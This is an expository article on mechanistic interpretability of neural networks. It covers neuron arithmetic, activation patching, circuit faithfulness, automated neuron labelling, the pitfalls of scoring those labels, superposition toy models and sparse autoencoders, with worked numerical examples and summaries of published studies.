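# How far neural networks can be interpreted: neurons, attention heads, probes and the prospects for a general science

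## How a network computes and what it means to interpret it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers specify the network's general layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to what the engineers want. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and usually nobody can say how the trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Interpretability is the field that studies this question. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Much of its recent work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots.

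Whether interpretation succeeds depends on how success is defined. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The review compares this work to reverse engineering an engine by taking it apart, guessing what each part does and then checking the guesses.

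### From text to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small) for each token in the text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

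r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) is the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP layer. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Much of the field's arithmetic rests on this fact, because a researcher can take a sum apart term by term.

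Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mix of information from their positions to the stream. In "The Colosseum is in", the network predicts the next word at the final "in", and a head there can bring in information from the position of "Colosseum". MLP layers work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account of the heads alone leaves out most of the network.

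After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's logit, its raw output score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

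### What one neuron does

An MLP layer consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small and 36,864 over its twelve layers. Each neuron does two things:

activation = f(w · x + b)

contribution to the stream = activation × v

Here x is the residual stream at one position, w is the neuron's list of reading weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a nonlinearity. The simplest common choice of f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output vector v is fixed once training ends, so only the activation varies with the input. The layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions, plus a constant in some models. Many newer models, including Llama, compute the activation by multiplying two readings of the stream together, but the second line of the formula still holds.

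If a stream has only two entries, x = (1, 2), and a neuron has reading weights (0.5, 1) and bias −1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 1 = 1.5. This is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 1.5. If the output vector is (0, 2), the neuron adds 1.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 3) to the stream, which becomes (1, 5). If the vocabulary has two words, "Rome" with the vector (0, 1) and "Paris" with (1, 0), the neuron raises the logit of "Rome" from 2 to 5 and leaves the logit of "Paris" at 1.

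Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split such an effect into two factors. One is a static score, the dot product of the word's vector with v, which is 2 for "Rome" whatever the input. The other is the activation, which is 1.5 on this input. The split builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which proposed that the reading weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and that the output vector is the value the match retrieves.

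The same neuron's effect on probability depends on the starting logits. Here it raises "Rome" from 73% to 98%. If "Rome" had started 3 logits behind "Paris", the same change in logits would have raised it from about 5% to 50%. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring effects as logit differences, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

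Ablation means switching a component off to see how the output changes. Setting the example neuron's activation to zero returns the stream to (1, 2), which removes the 3 that the neuron had added to "Rome". On the input (1, 0.25), the weighted sum is −0.25, so ReLU gives zero and ablating the neuron changes nothing.

This arithmetic covers a neuron's whole effect only in the last MLP layer, where nothing else reads the stream before the logits. A neuron in an earlier layer also changes what later neurons and heads read, so its full effect includes the resulting changes in their outputs. Even in the last layer, the effect of one contribution depends somewhat on the size of all the others, because most transformers rescale the stream before each reading (layer normalisation).

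A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the language of the text, whereas a neuron is part of the architecture. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. On this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, a feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along its direction, and features combine by addition. If (0, 1) were the direction for "the answer is an Italian city", the example neuron would have raised that feature from 2 to 5. Sharkey and colleagues report good evidence that some features behave this way, and also that the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features do, is false for some models. A feature's direction need not match that of any single neuron, and according to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions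 overlap.

### Ablation and activation patching

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for an activation. If a neuron's activation is usually 0.5, setting it to zero may put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Many experimenters therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of texts. If the example neuron's average were 0.5, mean ablation would leave a contribution of (0, 1) and remove 2 logits instead of 3. The two methods measure slightly different effects, so a reported result means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

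Activation patching is a more selective method that copies an activation from one run of the network into another to test what the activation causes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, the network processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". In the third, the network processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

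The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both of these are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them cannot reveal the parts that handle English or recognise that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead test for the parts that identify the language.

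Copying an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one, where the network fails, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer depends on parts A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing, although damaging A alone ruins the answer. If either part is enough, damaging A alone does no harm, although restoring it alone recovers the answer. The second case occurs in practice because some attention heads do little until another head fails, then take over part of its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a plain ablation would have made the original component look far less important than it was.

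Researchers often want to reuse such measurements, which requires assuming that an effect stays the same when other parts of the network change. For example, if patching a head changes a logit difference by 0.5, it should still do so after a change to another head upstream. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time generally cannot test this, because such experiments do not produce the necessary combinations of states. They ran the missing combinations for one pair of heads in GPT-2 small and found that the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The assumption held for that pair, in a result they call exploratory, but it still needs to be checked for others.

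When researchers have found a set of components and connections that seems to carry out some behaviour, they call it a circuit and ask about its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces what the network actually does. Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit and compute

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full network − nothing)

Each term is an average score over many prompts, usually a logit difference, and "nothing" means the network with every candidate component ablated. If the full network scores 5, the circuit alone 4 and nothing 1, faithfulness is 3/4. A second number, completeness, measures how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit itself is ablated. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and, despite the name, completeness 0.

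A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1, so it should not be read as a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits in the same small model. A score far above 1 can arise when the circuit leaves out components that normally suppress the behaviour. A circuit could also score 1 by leaving out helpful and harmful components whose effects cancel out. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed for several published circuits that the score also depends on how one ablates the rest of the network.

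### What is present, what the network uses, and what it computes

People who say that a network "knows" or "represents" something may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the information can be worked out from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information to produce its output. The strongest is that the network follows a particular algorithm, or sequence of steps, to get from input to answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinctions and notes that neuroscientists had to learn them too.

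A simple example shows the gap between the first two. Suppose the toy stream has a third entry that records whether the text is in English, and every later weight that reads this entry is zero. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, could then detect English with perfect accuracy. But ablating the entry would change nothing, because the network doesn't use it.

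Showing that a network does not use some information is hard, since an intervention can fail by changing too little. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A probe could identify the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, yet patching the activations at a single text position transferred the task to another prompt 0% of the time. Patching nearly all of the relevant positions together did transfer the task, because the network was using information spread across many positions.

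We can measure a neuron's effect clearly and still not know what algorithm produces it. If ablating a neuron lowers the logit for "Rome" by 3, the neuron might retrieve a fact about the Colosseum, respond to any mention of Italy, or amplify a result that earlier layers had computed. We can't determine which from behaviour alone. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Instead of adding and carrying, as a person would, the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect.

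### Three tests of an explanation

We can test an answer to any of these questions in increasingly strict ways. It should at least describe the cases that suggested it, but this is a low bar because people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. It should also predict new cases. If someone claims that a neuron responds to landmarks, the neuron should activate on landmarks nobody has tried yet, and not on hotels.

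The remaining test is intervention. An explanation of a part implies what should happen if that part changes, so an experimenter can change it and check. If the neuron promotes "Rome", forcing its activation up on an unrelated sentence should promote "Rome" there too. Causal abstraction formally requires that changes to the explanation and matching changes to the network have matching results.

An explanation can pass the last test and still fail the one before it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, as an example. If an activation predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they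 have found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

### Why access to every weight is not enough

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that researchers can record every weight and activation of a network, and they attribute the difficulty of interpreting it to complexity rather than hidden data. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already asked how neuroscientists would extract understanding from the data if they could measure a whole neural circuit in detail during behaviour.

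Anyone can predict a network's outputs perfectly by running a full copy of its weights, but understanding the network also requires a description short enough for a person to reason with. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that such a description need exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and three rules are enough never to lose, but nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording argued that much of what a capable network has learned is a long list of particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and that no summary will shorten such a list. They did allow that researchers might one day understand these networks.

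Their argument applies most strongly to the hope of explaining a whole network at once. Single behaviours have been easier to explain. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on simple tests of subject-verb agreement. But agreement is a rule, and rules are the part of a network's knowledge that one would expect to compress well.

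The circuit in that study consists of neurons, and there is a mathematical reason to start with them. If the residual stream is rotated and every weight that touches it is adjusted to match, the network behaves identically, so the stream's individual entries are no more special than any other directions in it. The neurons in an MLP layer can't be rotated this way because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons.

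## Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it

Researchers usually learn what a neuron responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most. They run a large set of texts or images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and rank the inputs by activation. The highest-ranked inputs are the neuron's top-activating examples. They look for something these examples share and name it. If the top twenty sentences all mention landmarks, the name might be "landmarks". The researchers then test the name on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

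### Units in image networks

Researchers developed this method on image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks. A unit in a convolutional network corresponds to a neuron, but it applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number.

A search through a dataset can only find pictures that the dataset contains. Feature visualisation avoids this limit by creating a new picture. A program starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation. It then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps until the picture activates the unit strongly. Someone still has to look at the result and decide what it shows.

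Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled images whose labels mark, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, from colours and textures to lamps and dogs. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled regions for each concept. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

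IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Both counts run over the whole dataset. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 300 and the two overlap on 80, then 320 pixels lie in at least one region and the score is 80/320, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their pixels. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

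Human raters checked the labels on AlexNet, an early image classifier. In its last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because the dataset had too few names for the simple patterns those units detect. A unit that responds to something outside the list of concepts scores badly, even if a person can easily tell what it responds to.

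In the same study, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Interpretable directions were therefore concentrated on the network's own units, as expected if the nonlinearity makes features tend to line up with them.

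### The sentiment neuron and multimodal neurons

Single units sometimes represent quite abstract properties. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in sequence, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. A threshold on just one of the network's 4,096 units classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When they fixed this unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative to match, although the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence. The label "sentiment" was thus supported both by new cases and by intervention, which is true of few neuron labels.

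*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text. One of its neurons responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, top-activating examples and feature visualisation made most neurons in one version of CLIP easy to interpret. Some labels also suggested ways to fool the network. For example, a "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this neuron to activate.

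CLIP can also often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. They suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated structure. If so, a complete list of neuron labels would still omit this ability.

### Letting one model describe another

People can't label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps:

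1. GPT-4 reads five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens each, with the neuron's activation beside every token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 reads the description and some new excerpts without their activations, and estimates on a scale from 0 to 10 how active the neuron is at each token. This is the simulation.
3. A program computes the correlation between the simulated and the real activations, and this is the description's score.

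According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), when a neuron is active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt to GPT-4 lists only the tokens with non-zero activations, to avoid long runs of zeros.

If a(i) is the real activation at token i, s(i) the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

score = Σ (a(i) − ā)(s(i) − s̄) / √[Σ (a(i) − ā)² × Σ (s(i) − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron has activations (0, 0, 0, 8) on the four words "from Milan to Rome". The description "the word Rome" might lead to the simulation (0, 0, 0, 4), which scores 1 because correlation measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall in proportion, whatever their scale. The broader description "Italian cities" might lead to (0, 4, 0, 4), which scores only 0.58 because it predicts an activation on "Milan" that did not occur. The score reflects this mistake only because the excerpt contains "Milan".

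GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly, and that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 but most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The average score was 0.151.

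Using GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to simulate the neurons is a weakness. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using a different model for each task, because a description based on a misunderstanding can still score well if the simulator shares that misunderstanding.

### Better scores

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce improved the procedure in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, so they described the two separately. One neuron had its strongest positive activations on phrases such as "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and its strongest negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest.

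Their main improvement was to generate 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and keep the best. A model trained on the best earlier descriptions generated the candidates, and a small simulator trained for the purpose scored them. For one neuron, a candidate about "technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or some $21,000 for the model.

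On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could revise each description using the simulator's score but made only about three attempts per neuron. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger model not specially trained as a simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Much of the apparent rise from 0.151 may come from changes in the simulator, the network and the texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, though it covers the features of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts).

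The descriptions have nonetheless been useful as a first guide. Arora and colleagues used them and the top examples to interpret their subject-verb agreement circuit, and found, among other things, a neuron that activates before forms of "be" in several languages. A later method, *NeuronScope* (2026), has several AI agents work together to describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, but it still uses the correlation score. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the newer model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two percentages do not measure the same thing, because the tools and criteria changed along with the models.

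### Descriptions that change with the corpus

A neuron's label may not hold beyond the texts used to choose it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated "neuron 221" of BERT, an early transformer from Google. The top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

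The researchers repeated the exercise with randomly chosen neurons and four datasets, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, 82% of the lists for random directions and only 14% of the lists of random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but they didn't show that the neuron stood for anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace them largely to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, and so to resemble each other. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space and so supplies a different group of neighbours.

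The "neurons" in this study are entries of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. There is no strong reason to expect these entries to be special directions. This may explain why random directions looked just as meaningful in BERT, whereas rotation destroyed most of the detectors in AlexNet. The warning about narrow datasets still applies to MLP neurons.

Some meanings held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern in any single dataset, and 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show it in one dataset and almost none would in all four.

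### False predictions and missed activations

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each neuron activates on everything the description covers and on nothing else. They measured two quantities:

precision = share of the cases covered by the description in which the neuron activates

recall = share of the cases in which the neuron activates that the description covers

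Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict, because it counts any activation above zero, and OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But the original scores did not help identify the better descriptions within this group, since their correlation with the new measure, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1.

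Such errors went undetected because the scoring procedure used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if at least one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the procedure misses the error about 99.5% of the time.

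Showing people the top examples and asking whether a description fits them is even less informative, because this measures only recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a neuron that activates on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
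| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pets, recall scores the overly broad description "animal" as highly as "pet", and precision does the same for the overly narrow "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) gives both a lower score than "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by removing half of a correct description's labels or adding false ones and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including correlation, but correlation failed when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, as Bills and colleagues had done. Choi and colleagues kept that mixture, with 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, so their higher scores have the same weakness.

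Part of the trouble is that vague wording makes a description hard to refute. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

They also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the network's behaviour as their labels suggest. If a set of neurons represents locations, copying their activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another should change which capital the model names. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the descriptions had missed neurons that mattered.

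### Whether clearly labelled neurons matter more

Even an accurate label leaves open how much the network depends on the neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit of an image classifier is for a single class of image:

selectivity = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

Here μ(max) is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ(rest) is its average on all the others. Averages of 9 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit and compared the damage with its selectivity. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In one that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. They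 warned that focusing on highly selective units may be misleading, but added that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes and that features might behave differently.

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the loss in the worst-affected class. I think this settles most of the disagreement, because a bed detector can matter for recognising rooms with beds and still have little effect on an average over 365 classes.

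Ablating one unit at a time may not reveal what that unit contributes, because other units may duplicate it. It also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a loss term that rewards or penalises it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) recounts their follow-up work, which found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural distortions of an image, and higher selectivity made them more robust to deliberate attacks. The 2023 study itself found that selective units matter for learning early in training.

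### Weaker activations

Top-activating examples show only a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues drew theirs from a corpus of more than ten billion tokens and showed the model that wrote the descriptions only 10 to 20 excerpts at a time. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover. For instance, some neurons with biblical labels were active on text that had nothing to do with the Bible.

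Cammarata reports that a neuron's weaker activations are usually for inputs related to its main subject. A neuron for Donald Trump activates more weakly for his associates and MAGA hats, and a neuron for the Titanic activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. But if a neuron activates strongly for one subject and weakly for an unrelated one, its top examples will all concern the first subject, and the neuron will seem to have a single meaning even though it is polysemantic.

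## Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). A neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation of such neurons, which are called polysemantic.

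The hypothesis relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons. However, when two directions overlap, activating one feature looks like weakly activating the other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Few passages of text mention Martin Luther King and few describe music, so those two features would seldom interfere.

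### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of n feature strengths, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction representing one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) takes the dot product of h with each direction to read back each feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and the output, giving more important features more weight.

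If three equally important features have to fit into two dimensions, the best overlapping arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. With b at zero and every active feature at strength 1, the results are:

| Active features | h | Before ReLU | Output |
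|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the two false readings of −0.5. Two active features are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out.

Whether the triangle reduces error depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared error of the triangle is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average, p, for the third, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If p is 0.01, the errors are about 0.00015 and 0.0099, so the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and for more frequent features, leaving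 one out gives the smaller error.

The nonlinearity matters too. When exactly one feature is active at strength 1 and all features are equally important, the loss summed over the possible cases is

loss = Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second measures interference. Without ReLU, the triangle would score 0 + 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is worse than the 1 that comes from dropping a feature. With ReLU, the negative dot products cost nothing and the triangle scores 0. This is why a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

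Accordingly, a trained network given five features of varying importance and two dimensions kept only the two most important when the features were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's output. ReLU does not remove this positive interference, so the network learned a slightly negative bias b to cut it off.

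If the two entries of h are neurons, at most one direction of the triangle can lie along a neuron's axis, so at least one neuron must respond to several features. Correlations between features affect which ones share a dimension. In further experiments, features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions, while those that always occurred together tended to have directions at right angles. This may be why polysemantic neurons often respond to unrelated things, which are less likely to appear in the same place and interfere. Bricken and colleagues suggest this explanation for a neuron that responds to many languages other than English, because a passage is rarely in two languages.

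Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is active in only one context, the network predicts that word perfectly, but in the other contexts three words are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is active in two contexts, two words are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to predict the next word therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts.

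### Sparse autoencoders

Since they could not train such neurons away, Bricken and colleagues tried to recover the features from a finished network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and fᵢ is how strongly the SAE uses it on this input. Researchers call such an entry a latent, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features the network really has. The reading weights eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ are also learned. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. λ sets the balance between the two parts.

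Neither part would be enough by itself. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy x, neuron by neuron. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation vector its own entry. It would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but would explain nothing. Their TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

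Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds in the same way. The neuron whose activations best match the latent's responds to many languages. When the researchers forced the latent to its maximum while the network continued a list of numbers, the network produced Arabic script, which further supports the label.

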